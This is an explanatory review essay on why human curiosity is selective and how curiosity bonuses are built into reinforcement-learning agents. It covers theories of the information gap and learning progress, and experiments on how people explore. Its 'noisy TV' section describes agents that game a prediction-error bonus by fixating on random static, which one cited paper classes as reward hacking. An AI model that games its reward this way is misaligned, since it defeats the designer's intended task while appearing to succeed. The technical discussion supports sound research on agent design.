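# Why human curiosity is selective, and what this teaches about intrinsic motivation in artificial agents

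## What curiosity is and how it is built into a machine

Curiosity is a desire for information that does not depend on an outside reward. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century, and since about 1990 computer scientists have built a counterpart into artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from the results. In both cases curiosity is selective, and it can select badly. A person may look up which instrument was designed to sound like a human singing (the violin) but leave a letter with medical results unopened. An agent that plays a video game and gets a bonus whenever it fails to predict what comes next can get stuck watching a screen of static in the game, because static never becomes predictable.

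The trivia answer changes nothing in the person's life, while the letter might change which treatment they seek. The agent's problem is that its bonus does not distinguish what is unpredictable from what is learnable, and bad news plays no part in its behaviour. An engineer who looks to human curiosity for a better bonus therefore has to decide which parts of human selectivity would help an agent and which are faults.

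### Defining and measuring the wish to know

Researchers have not settled on one definition of curiosity. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023), a review of the neuroscience and the computer models, reports growing agreement that curious behaviour seeks or reacts to information and does not aim at completing a task. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) argues that an observer often cannot tell whether the motive comes from within. For example, a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may expect the view to contain something useful. Kidd and Hayden therefore prefer to define curiosity more loosely, as a drive for information, whether or not the motive comes from within.

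Experimenters answer this objection in practice by offering non-instrumental information, which cannot change what a person will do or earn. van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, showed participants a vase of twenty red and blue marbles, each colour worth a sum of money, and told them that the computer would draw one marble and add or subtract its value. The draw counted whether or not participants saw it, so seeing it could not change what they earned. Information is non-instrumental in the relevant sense only if the participant believes that it is. Two of the 37 people in the first experiment came away believing that they could influence the outcome, and the researchers excluded them.

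There are four common ways to measure curiosity in such a setting. The simplest is to ask for a rating. Van Lieshout and colleagues asked people how curious they were about each draw, on a scale from 1 to 4, and then revealed half of the outcomes regardless of the ratings. Ratings are easy to collect but open to the usual biases of self-report, so a second measure is whether people will wait to see the outcome. When participants had to wait an extra three to six seconds to see the marble, they chose to do so on 45.4% of trials.

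The two measures agree reasonably well. In *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (Spitzer, Janz and colleagues, 2023), 41 people rated twenty trivia questions and then chose, for each one, whether to skip ahead or wait 5 to 25 seconds for the answer. The odds of waiting were roughly three times as high when a person's rating was one standard deviation above their own average.

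The third measure is payment. In *Real or bogus*, an economic experiment on phishing, 55% of participants would pay something to learn which lottery had determined their payoff, a fact of no further use to them. The fourth is free choice, where the experimenter sets out several things to explore and watches what people pick and when they leave. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* used this approach, with minimal instructions and no external reward. Free choice comes closest to ordinary life, but curious and bored people can behave the same way. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, give the example of a patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room, who may be drawn by a headline or may just be escaping the monotony. They recommend pairing such tasks with questionnaires on both states.

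Interest is a lasting tendency to return to one subject, unlike a momentary wish to know. None of the four measures captures it when taken once, because a person can wait twenty seconds for a fact about sharks and never think of sharks again. Seiler and Dan distinguish curiosity as a passing state from curiosity as a stable trait. Questionnaires exist for the trait, but their scores describe a general appetite for new knowledge. To find an interest in birds or chess, a researcher has to track what someone returns to over weeks or years.

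Information avoidance means preventing or delaying getting available information that may be unwelcome, as when someone leaves a letter unopened. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* distinguishes an active form, such as refusing an appointment at which a doctor is likely to discuss a diagnosis, from a passive form, such as never asking the question. The passive form is hard to detect because there is no act to record. Much of the research focuses on valence, meaning whether a person expects good or bad news. Researchers measure avoidance by asking people what they would rather not know, by counting refusals when information is offered for free, or by letting people pay to stay ignorant.

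A delay in asking for an answer is weak evidence of avoidance by itself. In *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, participants who were curious about an answer took longer to ask for it than those who were not (4.19 seconds against 3.08) and looked at more hints first, apparently because they wanted to work it out for themselves. An experimenter who counted every delay as avoidance would have classed some of the most curious participants as the least curious.

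### Learning from reward

Artificial curiosity is built within reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program improves through trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called a policy, and it learns by adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that the agent usually tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

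A reward of zero adds nothing to this sum and gives the agent no information about which action to take. In many tasks, the reward is zero almost everywhere. If a reward requires ten particular moves in a row and four moves are available each time, an agent that moves at random will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested an agent on a task of this kind, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, could step forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees or do nothing, and earned one point for reaching the goal. With that point as its only reward, the agent did not find the goal in any trial.

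The remedy is to give the agent a second source of reward. Extrinsic reward is what the task or environment gives, such as points or money. Intrinsic reward, which researchers also call an exploration bonus, is reward that the agent generates for itself to drive exploration. The total at step $t$ is

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ a weight that the designer sets. In the nine-room maze, an agent with a bonus for failed predictions typically learned to reach the goal every time. The weight can be small. In a preliminary trial on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues set it at 0.01, without any tuning, and scores improved in four.

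A curiosity bonus can also help when extrinsic reward is plentiful but deceptive, meaning that following each small improvement leads away from the solution. Oudeyer (2018) argues in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a curious learner can solve such problems because it ignores those rewards for a while and builds up a range of skills.

Reward can come from inside an animal or machine, although textbook diagrams show it arriving from the environment. Barto explains that the "agent" in those diagrams is only the component that learns from reward. In an animal, the machinery that produces the reward signal is part of the nervous system. The learning procedure works the same way on any number it receives, whatever the source. This makes curiosity easy to add to a machine as a bonus. However, the procedure does not treat the bonus as only an aid to the task, so if the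 bonus outweighs the points, the agent will learn to collect the bonus.

### What a bonus can reward

Designers have to choose what the bonus should reward, and four options recur. One way to compare them is to imagine a room with a locked door and a machine that flips a fair coin at the press of a button. The lock opens with a fixed pattern of turns, which a patient learner can work out.

Novelty is how rarely the learner has encountered a state so far. Heads and tails are novel on the first few flips and familiar after a hundred. The space behind the door remains novel until the learner has visited it several times.

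Surprise, or prediction error, is how far an observation departs from what the learner predicted. The best forecast for a fair coin is a probability of one half for heads, so the error is one half on every flip, no matter how many flips the learner has seen. With the lock, the learner makes many wrong predictions at first and none once it knows the pattern.

Novelty and surprise usually occur together, both in experiments and in everyday life, but they can be separated. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of the endlessly repeating sequence AAAB. B appears a third as often as A, which makes it more novel, but anyone who has noticed the pattern expects it. If the letters are instead drawn at random in the same proportions, B is surprising too. *Novelty is not surprise* similarly notes that a state can be novel even when the learner is certain which action leads to it, as with a room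 behind a lock the learner has just learned to open.

Information gain is how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose a learner starts with no idea how the coin is weighted. If the first flip comes up heads, the estimated chance of heads rises from one half to two thirds. After a hundred flips, fifty of them heads, one more head raises the estimate only from 0.500 to 0.505. The learner has almost nothing left to learn from the coin, although each flip is as hard to predict as ever. At the lock, every failed attempt rules out some patterns until one remains.

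Learning progress is the rate at which the learner's predictions or performance improve with practice. It soon falls to zero at the coin machine, but at the lock it stays positive while the learner is improving and falls to zero only after mastery. Learning progress usually rises and falls with information gain, but an observer can estimate it from results alone by comparing recent errors with earlier ones.

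### The noisy TV problem

The coin and the lock also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove, such as not knowing the lock's pattern or how the coin is weighted. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data removes, such as the result of the next flip of a coin known to be fair. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best available model. Prediction error is a good guide to where an agent should explore only when it comes from too little data, but the agent observes only the total error from all four sources.

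A noisy TV is a source of endless unpredictable and useless observations that can capture a curious agent. The standard version is a television that shows static, or one that jumps to a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. A bonus for prediction error normally shrinks as the agent learns, but an agent watching the screen keeps collecting it because there is nothing to learn. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, since the agent maximises the reward the designer wrote but defeats its purpose. Even a small bonus can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless bonus of 0.02 per step is worth 2 in total, twice as much as a single point for reaching the goal immediately.

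The strength of the pull depends on the bonus and the noise. A coin machine holds an agent that seeks surprise, but an agent that seeks novelty moves on once both faces are familiar. A screen that never shows the same picture twice holds both agents. The trap does not require true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out in their maze study that a weak model or a partial view of the environment causes the same problem. An agent that seeks surprise also gets stuck at a lock whose pattern is too complicated for its model.

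The same study tested the thought experiment by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still came to reach the goal consistently when given enough time. At the least, the television makes agents waste a lot of experience, and whether it traps them permanently varies with the design.

### Two fields that borrow from each other

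The idea of rewarding a machine for exploring grew out of a dispute about what motivates animals. In the mid-twentieth century, an influential theory held that all motivation derives from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Barto recounts the findings that overturned it. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, or crossed an electrified grid to reach one, and monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other external reward. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration is rewarding in itself and that novelty, surprise and complexity are among its triggers.

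In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a "world model", a component that predicts how the environment will react. An earlier design of his had rewarded the controller whenever the model's predictions failed. He recognized that in an environment with some randomness, such a controller would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding expected improvement in the model instead. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly lawful, this method reduced prediction error up to ten times faster than random search.

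*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one of the later attempts to avoid the trap, which computed errors only on features of the scene that the agent could affect. This excluded the noise from a television playing in the background. When other researchers gave the agent a remote control, it could affect the noise, so the method no longer excluded it.

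Researchers studying human curiosity and engineers building artificial agents now use each other's ideas. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) took algorithms that engineers had developed for machines and fitted them to the choices of people in an environment with a random region modelled on the noisy TV. The people kept returning to that region. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) cited evidence that humans monitor their own learning progress as the inspiration for a new bonus for agents. An agent that copied all of this human behaviour would monitor its learning progress but also keep returning to random regions.

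Several kinds of evidence can help tell these sides apart. Theorists work out what a learner with limited time and memory should be curious about, which gives a standard for judging both people and agents. Choice experiments can put novelty in one place and learnable material in another and record where people go. Brain recordings can show whether the prospect of information engages the same cells as the prospect of juice or money, but not, on their own, whether those cells drive the choice. Surveys can cover medical letters and other bad news that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but they rely on what people say they would do. Research on identity and interest follows attachments that last beyond a single session, usually with less control over their causes. With artificial agents, an experimenter can change the bonus while keeping everything else the same, and can rerun the same maze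 with a television added.

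## Theories of what a learner should be curious about

Several theories hold that curiosity is selective because learners lack the time to study everything. Each gives an account of which topic a learner would benefit most from studying in the next hour. An older theory, which has attracted the most attention, starts from the experience of noticing that one does not know something.

### The information gap

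*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer so often disappoints. Hunger is similarly urgent until a meal ends it.

The information gap is the distance between what a person knows and what they want to know. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Li and Tuzhilin (2026) infer from this that the same amount of missing information can make one person curious and not another, because they want to know different amounts. They also infer that a person who knows nothing about a subject feels indifferent to it, because they cannot tell that anything is missing.

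In *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, Golman and Loewenstein (2014) distinguish three cases: a person may know the answer to a question, have the question in mind without knowing the answer, or never have thought of the question. An information gap exists only in the second case. Each question with a gap also has an attention weight, which depends on how important, salient and surprising the question is.

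Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, condense the theory into a formula:

$$C_i \propto w_i H_i.$$

Loewenstein's theory can be written as $C_i = w_i H_i$, where $C_i$ is curiosity about question $i$, $w_i$ is the question's attention weight and $H_i$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the question is which planet is hottest. A person who thinks all eight planets equally likely has an entropy of 3 bits, a person evenly torn between Venus and Mercury has 1 bit, and a person who knows it is Venus has none. If curiosity depended on uncertainty alone, the person who knew least would be the most curious, so the theory assumes that attention grows with knowledge. If the weight is 0.1 for the first person and 0.8 for the second, their curiosity is 0.3 and 0.8. Loewenstein did not specify how fast the weight grows, so the theory predicts that curiosity peaks at partial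 knowledge but not exactly where.

The claim that people must notice a gap is easier to test. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026), about 500 people in each of two experiments took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana, then could read or skip each of six chapters on the subject. Half saw a bar showing how much they already knew about each chapter's topic. When the bar showed moderate knowledge (33% or 67%), they were more likely to read the chapter than the other half, who saw only its title. Both groups had gaps, so the difference came from pointing them out. But the bar may also have made people want a better score, and the experiment does not separate that wish from curiosity about elephants.

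### The value of one more hour

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, begin with the purpose of curiosity. They imagine a learner who will meet some topics again and will earn a reward for responding correctly when that happens. The value of the learner's knowledge is

$$V = \sum_k p_k c_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of needing topic $k$ and $c_k$ is the learner's confidence, meaning the estimated probability of responding correctly. An hour on one topic changes only the confidence for that topic. Its value is therefore the need for the topic times the gain in confidence, and the learner should choose the topic for which this product is largest. Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is the mechanism by which people approximate this rule.

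The result depends on how confidence grows with study. Suppose it grows slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near mastery, and equals $1/(1+e^{-(t-4)})$ after $t$ hours.

| Hours already spent | Confidence now | Confidence after one more hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| 3.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.01 |

If the learner is equally likely to need each of the three topics, the half-known one is the best choice by a wide margin. If the learner is ten times as likely to need the unknown topic as the half-known one, the unknown topic's value rises to 0.29 on the same scale, and it becomes the best choice. The two are equally valuable when the learner is a little more than eight times as likely to need the unknown topic.

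Now suppose that confidence after $t$ hours of study is $1-e^{-t}$, so each hour adds less than the one before. The first hour adds 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09. If all topics are equally needed, the learner always gains most by spending the next hour on the topic it has studied least.

Dubey and Griffiths used this second kind of curve and still found a case in which a half-known topic is the most valuable to study. In many environments, people are likely to meet again what they have met often. Someone in San Francisco has more reason to wonder about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, though that changes if they take a job in Kakamega. If need is proportional to past exposure, the value of another hour of study after $t$ hours is proportional to $t e^{-t}$. This peaks after one hour, at a confidence of 0.63, because the learner rarely needs unfamiliar topics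 and has little left to learn about very familiar ones.

They tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their confidence and curiosity for each question, then chose which answers to reveal before a quiz on ten of the questions. Each reveal took ten seconds. The computer picked the quiz questions at random for one group, and for the other it favoured questions the participant had felt confident about. Revealing an answer raises confidence from $c$ to almost 1, a gain of about $1-c$, so with a random quiz people should reveal the answers they know least. If the chance of a question appearing is proportional to $c$, the value becomes $c(1-c)$, which peaks at 0.25 when confidence is one half and falls to 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. The analysis included 253 participants, and each group's choices followed the pattern predicted for its quiz. In the group whose quiz favoured confident answers,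 the fitted curve peaked at a confidence of about 0.48.

Both groups saw the same questions, so the content of the questions cannot explain the difference. But each correct answer in the quiz earned eight cents, which gave people a financial reason to seek the information. Dubey and Griffiths count any information-seeking as curiosity, whatever the motive. Under the narrower definition, which excludes outside rewards, the experiment shows that people study sensibly for a paid test, but not whether they weigh need in the same way without a reward.

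Research on "why" questions comes closer to curiosity in the narrow sense. People may wonder why a piecrust is soggy, but hardly anyone wonders why a clock reads 1:37. When people rated questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns, they were most curious if they expected the answer to teach them something new and to be useful later. The causation could run either way, since curious people may talk themselves into seeing a use for the answer. Usefulness does seem to have some effect, because people became more curious about a scientific topic, and searched for more information on it, after experimenters presented it as valuable to society. This result supports the rational analysis only loosely, though, because a topic can be valuable to society without being one that a person is likely to need.

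### Learning progress

To apply the rational analysis, a learner must estimate how much it will learn in the next hour. The learning-progress theory proposes an easy-to-compute estimate, the amount it learned in the last hour. In the theory's simplest form, curiosity about a topic is proportional to recent learning progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward improvement in a world model was an early version for machines, and later researchers suggested that the human brain does something similar.

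This explains how a learner could avoid getting stuck on an unlearnable topic. A learner drawn to progress would leave the coin machine, while one drawn to whatever is half-known would stay. Frustration might have the same effect in people even if they don't track their progress. Ten and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant side of curiosity may eventually drive a person away from a problem they cannot solve.

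The remedy depends on measuring progress accurately, which is difficult when performance is noisy. Suppose a learner guesses the result of a coin flip 20 times, then another 20 times, and compares the two success rates. The rates will typically differ by about 0.16 by chance alone, which could be mistaken for substantial progress. To bring the typical difference down to 0.05, the learner would need 200 guesses in each batch. But larger batches take longer, and the learner's rate of progress may have changed by the time the estimate is ready.

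Judging a topic by past progress also biases a learner against new topics. On the S-shaped curve above, the first hour adds 0.03 and the second adds 0.07, so a learner who judges by the first hour underestimates the second by more than half. Halfway up, an hour that adds 0.245 is followed by one that adds 0.195, so the learner overestimates the next hour by about a quarter. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review of research on learning and education, describes a feedback loop in which progress is rewarding and so increases curiosity, which leads to more learning. On an S-shaped curve, such a loop would start slowly, and some learners would give up before their progress sped up.

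Dubey and Griffiths also object that a learner can make progress on many things at once, and the theory does not rank them by usefulness. A person memorising a telephone directory, for example, makes steady progress on something of little use. A designer can weight topics by importance, but then the learner again has to estimate what it will need.

### Seven theories of the inverted U

People are often most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they are moderately confident that they know it, so a plot of curiosity against confidence forms an inverted U. Ten and colleagues compared seven theories that predict or imply this pattern. They call a theory normative if it states a goal, such as maximising knowledge in limited time, and derives what an ideal learner should do. A process theory describes a psychological mechanism that produces curiosity, whether or not the result is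 ideal.

| Theory | Kind | When curiosity about a topic is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rational analysis | Normative | Need times the gain in confidence is largest |
| Optimal metacognitive control | Normative | Importance times the gain in test performance is largest |
| Learning progress | Normative, with a proposed process | Competence is improving fastest |
| Conflict | Process | Several strong but incompatible answers compete |
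| Information gap | Process | A question holds attention and its answer is uncertain |
| Region of proximal learning | Process | The answer feels close but will not come to mind |
| Achievement motivation | Process | The chance of success is about one half |

The three normative theories are nearly the same. In each, the learner should choose the topic where more study would most increase their total competence across many topics. The theories differ mainly in how they weight the topics. Optimal metacognitive control, which Son and Sethi developed in 2006 for students preparing for a test, weights each topic by its importance to the student. The learning-progress version that Ten and colleagues analyse uses no weights, so it favours breadth of skills over usefulness.

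The process theories suggest how a person could approximate this ideal without calculating anything. Having two competing answers, or no answer to a familiar question, indicates that the person knows something relevant but not enough. Ten and colleagues propose that such signals lead people to situations where they are likely to learn, and that the inverted U is a by-product. They present this as speculation, and the inverted U cannot confirm it because all seven theories can produce one.

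The theories differ in some of their finer predictions. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue is often intensely curious even though no rival names compete, which fits the region of proximal learning better than conflict theory. The theories also disagree about the level of confidence at which curiosity peaks. The peak is at 0.63 in Dubey and Griffiths's formula for familiar environments, 0.37 in the entropy formula that they attribute to Loewenstein, and 0.5 in achievement motivation. In the region of proximal learning, curiosity keeps rising until the answer comes to mind. Most experiments test only whether curiosity peaks somewhere between the extremes, which does little to distinguish these theories.

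### What a learner cannot know in advance

The argument that learners should prefer half-known topics holds only for certain learning curves and certain patterns of need. Ten and colleagues correct Dubey and Griffiths's claim that their qualitative predictions hold for any curve on which confidence rises with exposure. Confidence rises with study on both curves in the worked example, but when need is equal, the newest topic is the best one to study on the curve with diminishing returns, and the half-known topic is the best one on the S-shaped curve. A person who prefers half-known topics may therefore be choosing well or badly, depending on the subject.

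A learner who has never tried a subject does not know its learning curve, and the first hour may reveal little. If the curve is S-shaped, progress starts slowly, and a gain of 0.03 in confidence looks almost the same as the zero gain from a subject the learner can't learn. Learners can extrapolate from similar subjects, as some learning-progress algorithms do, but the estimate is least reliable for the least familiar subjects.

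Even a learner who knew the curves could go wrong by looking only one hour ahead. Suppose a familiar topic offers a steady gain of 0.05 an hour, and the learner needs it as much as the unknown topic with the S-shaped curve. The familiar topic offers more than the first hour of the unknown one, so the learner never starts the unknown topic and gains 0.40 in eight hours instead of 0.96. Lopes and Oudeyer, whose 2012 analysis Ten and colleagues discuss, argued that always taking the largest immediate gain is close to optimal if returns diminish. An S-shaped curve doesn't meet that condition because its returns increase at first. Adding some randomness to the strategy's choices weakens the assumptions it needs, and in this example occasional random hours would at least lead the learner to start the unknown topic.

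The simple sum also treats topics as independent, which Dubey and Griffiths acknowledge is a simplification. Learning the alphabet, for example, is valuable mostly because it lets a person read other things. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) therefore separates the immediate value of answering a question from the value of the further questions it opens. It also accounts for the resources needed to ask and the value of leaving the question open for now. This is more realistic but harder to apply, because a learner who doesn't know the answer can hardly list the questions it will raise.

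All three normative theories also assume a fixed list of topics, which causes a problem when the learner discovers a new one. Suppose a learner has a confidence of 0.9 on each of three equally likely topics, so that the value of its knowledge is 0.9. If it discovers a fourth, equally likely topic and knows nothing about it, the calculated value falls to 0.675. By this measure, the discovery is a loss, even though the learner is no worse prepared than before and can now study the new topic.

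People's own judgments of learning are a poor substitute for these missing estimates. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a fake assessment, supposedly to predict which explanations would teach them most, and then randomly labeled explanations "high" or "low." Participants believed they had learned more from the explanations labeled "high" and found them more satisfying. People may judge learning more reliably before it happens than afterward. In a task where researchers could use a statistical model to calculate how much each answer would teach, people were more curious about the questions with more to teach, though this task was far simpler than choosing a subject to study.

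### Bad news and neglected subjects

The rational analysis cannot explain information avoidance. The probability of needing a topic is never negative, and in this model confidence never falls with exposure, so the value of learning is never below zero. Such a learner might ignore information but would never give anything up to avoid it. Yet many people decline to learn their HIV status even when the test is free and the result would help them choose treatment. Dubey and Griffiths mention this case as a problem for future work. Errors in estimating need do not explain it, because a person who fears a positive result has good reason to expect the information to matter. Golman and Loewenstein can explain avoidance, but only by adding the assumption that some beliefs are painful to think about, which is unrelated to efficient learning.

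Indifference is harder to assess, because the theories can explain some of it. A person may not need a subject, may be unable to make progress in it, or may never have thought of its questions. But two pupils may have the same marks in mathematics, improve at the same rate and have the same use for it later, yet one does extra problems at home and the other never opens the book outside class. The formula has the same values for both, so they should be equally curious.

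A defender of the rational analysis can reply that the second pupil underestimates how useful or learnable mathematics is. Dubey and Griffiths allow for such mistakes and use them to explain the appeal of British detective dramas, in which good acting makes an invented murder seem like something the viewer needs to solve. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher can attribute any case of indifference to a low estimate unless someone has measured the estimate separately. Measuring it would still not explain why the two pupils arrived at different estimates from the same marks. The second pupil may believe that mathematics is for other people, and the theory does not explain where that belief comes from.

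## Experiments in which people choose what to explore

It is hard to measure how much a pupil could learn from another hour of mathematics. Experimenters therefore design simple environments in which they control what has a pattern and what is random, and record what people choose to explore. People respond to both learning progress and novelty, but results differ on which matters more. People also often spend a good deal of time on the random parts.

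### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people divide their time among four guessing activities, each with its own family of cartoon monsters. A participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out at once whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. For example, a monster with a big flame liked fries and one with a small flame liked salad. Members of the next family differed in two features, only one of which mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth family, the computer assigned the food at random every time, so participants could not improve by looking for a rule or memorising individual monsters.

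Everyone played 15 compulsory rounds with each family and then 250 rounds in which they chose which family to play, for a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers asked 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them there would be a test. They gave the other 186 no goal beyond finishing the rounds.

| Family | Share of free rounds, told to learn for a test | Share of free rounds, left free |
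|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One irrelevant feature | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people preparing for a test spent about 92 of their 250 rounds (37%) on the one family that nobody could learn, well above the 25% that an even split would give it. They spent more time on it than the free group did, mostly by spending less on the easiest family. Both groups gave the hardest learnable family about the same share.

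The instruction probably explains some of this. It was to "maximize your learning about all the 4 families", so a conscientious person had a reason to keep working on the family with the worst score. The free group's 23.4% is not evidence of good judgement, because it does not differ reliably from 25%. This group neither favoured nor avoided the random family.

Despite the wasted rounds, the people preparing for a test learned more. The researchers counted a family as mastered after 13 correct guesses in 15 rounds, which someone guessing blindly would achieve about once in 270 attempts. In the test group, 88 of the 196 people (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 (28%) in the free group. People who chose moderately difficult families did best. Those who fell short had tended to choose families that were too hard for them if they were in the test group, and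 too easy if they were in the free group.

To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's decisions. The model gives family $i$ a value

$$U_i = w_{PC}\,PC_i + w_{LP}\,LP_i,$$

where $PC_i$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family. $LP_i$ stands for learning progress and is the size of the difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those rounds. The higher a family's value, the more likely the model is to choose it. The two weights vary from person to person, and someone with a negative $w_{PC}$ prefers families they are bad at.

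The researchers compared models using a score that measures misfit and adds a penalty for every extra parameter, so lower is better. A model that chooses at random scores 693, and the full model averaged 492. The full model also fit better than the versions with only one of the two terms for 71% of the test group and 74% of the free group.

This is good evidence that people's choices depended on learning progress, but weaker evidence that people sought it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.06 in the test group and 0.08 in the free group. Individual weights varied so widely that many must have been negative, meaning that those people tended to leave a family when their performance was changing.

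Luck alone produces apparent progress in the random family, about 0.14 on average, just as it does when someone guesses coin flips. A fully mastered family shows no progress. A learner who followed this measure would leave mastered families promptly but could still return to the random one.

Even so, the people who followed progress did better. The researchers compared participants who mainly followed progress with others who mainly chose whatever they scored worst on. After about 80 rounds, the second group moved increasingly from the hardest learnable family to the random one. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the second group. This fits the theory that attention to progress keeps learners away from unlearnable tasks. However, the causation may also run the other way, because someone starting to work out the hardest family makes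 progress there and will look like someone who follows progress.

### Hide and seek with adults and children

An earlier experiment found no sign that adults follow learning progress. As *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* recounts, participants chose among 64 games and reported how much they were improving, but their reports did not predict their next choice. They moved from easier to harder games and generally preferred new ones. Because people may be poor judges of their own progress, the later study calculated it from behaviour.

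The analysis covered 55 adults, mostly students, who played hide and seek with three characters on a screen. A character disappeared behind a long hedge, the participant clicked where it might reappear, and it came out. One character kept reappearing around the same spot for a long time, but with a lot of random scatter. Another had little scatter but often moved to a new spot, and the third was in between. Participants could change characters at any time, and the game ended once any character had hidden 35 times.

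The researchers defined learning progress as the drop in a participant's error from one guess to the next. When progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of leaving the current character were about 12% lower. When people did leave, both novelty and expected progress predicted which of the other two characters they would choose. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4 for novelty and by 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

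Participants' guesses improved over time for two of the characters but not for the one whose hiding places were most scattered, which they also liked least. This suggests some distaste for noise. However, participants could still learn roughly where that character hid, so it was not a true noisy TV.

When progress is measured from one guess to the next, a lucky guess after a bad one counts as a large improvement. The adults may have stayed because they enjoyed being right. The analysis did not include the size of the error as a rival explanation, so it cannot rule this out.

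In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, the same team (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) gave a touchscreen version of the game to 102 children in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and analysed data from 87 of them. The children played for about four minutes on average. When they switched characters, they favoured those that were more novel (odds ratio 1.34) and those with higher expected learning progress (1.42). Expected error had no detectable effect.

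The evidence for progress is fragile. The uncertainty interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.99, barely excluding 1, which would mean no effect. The children did not get better at the game as a group, so much of their calculated "progress" may have been random fluctuation. The researchers also excluded 15 children who had not played at least ten rounds with every character, which removed some of the least exploratory children.

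Children who improved tended to stay with a character while they were making progress. In the fitted model, children who did not improve were more likely to leave as their progress rose, and they also tended to stay with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues note that staying with familiar characters could be a cause or a result of poor performance. They suggest that some children like familiar situations because they feel in control of them.

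### Avoiding uncertainty and avoiding effort

Even people who are trying to learn sometimes choose to explore what they already know more about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir and colleagues had 194 people play up to 22 rounds of a card game with four tables and two decks on each. The cards came in two colours, and participants had to learn which deck on each table had more of a given colour. On each turn, they chose one of two tables offered by the computer and turned over a card there. They earned nothing for turning over cards, but after an unpredictable number of turns they took a test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer.

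The researchers compared three rules that a sensible learner might follow. It could choose the table where the next card should reduce uncertainty most, the table it is most uncertain about now, or the table where it has seen the fewest cards. Current uncertainty predicted people's choices best. Contrary to the last rule, people tended to return to tables where they had already seen more cards. Simulated learners that chose by current uncertainty did the same, because when two decks are nearly alike, a learner can see many cards and still not know which deck has more of the colour. A student who followed a similar rule when preparing for a test would go back to the random monsters.

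However, when people knew very little about either of the tables on offer, they tended to choose the one they knew better. This reversal occurred when their combined uncertainty about the two tables was above a threshold, as it was on about a fifth of turns. An ideal learner would have no reason to do this, since only the difference between the tables should matter.

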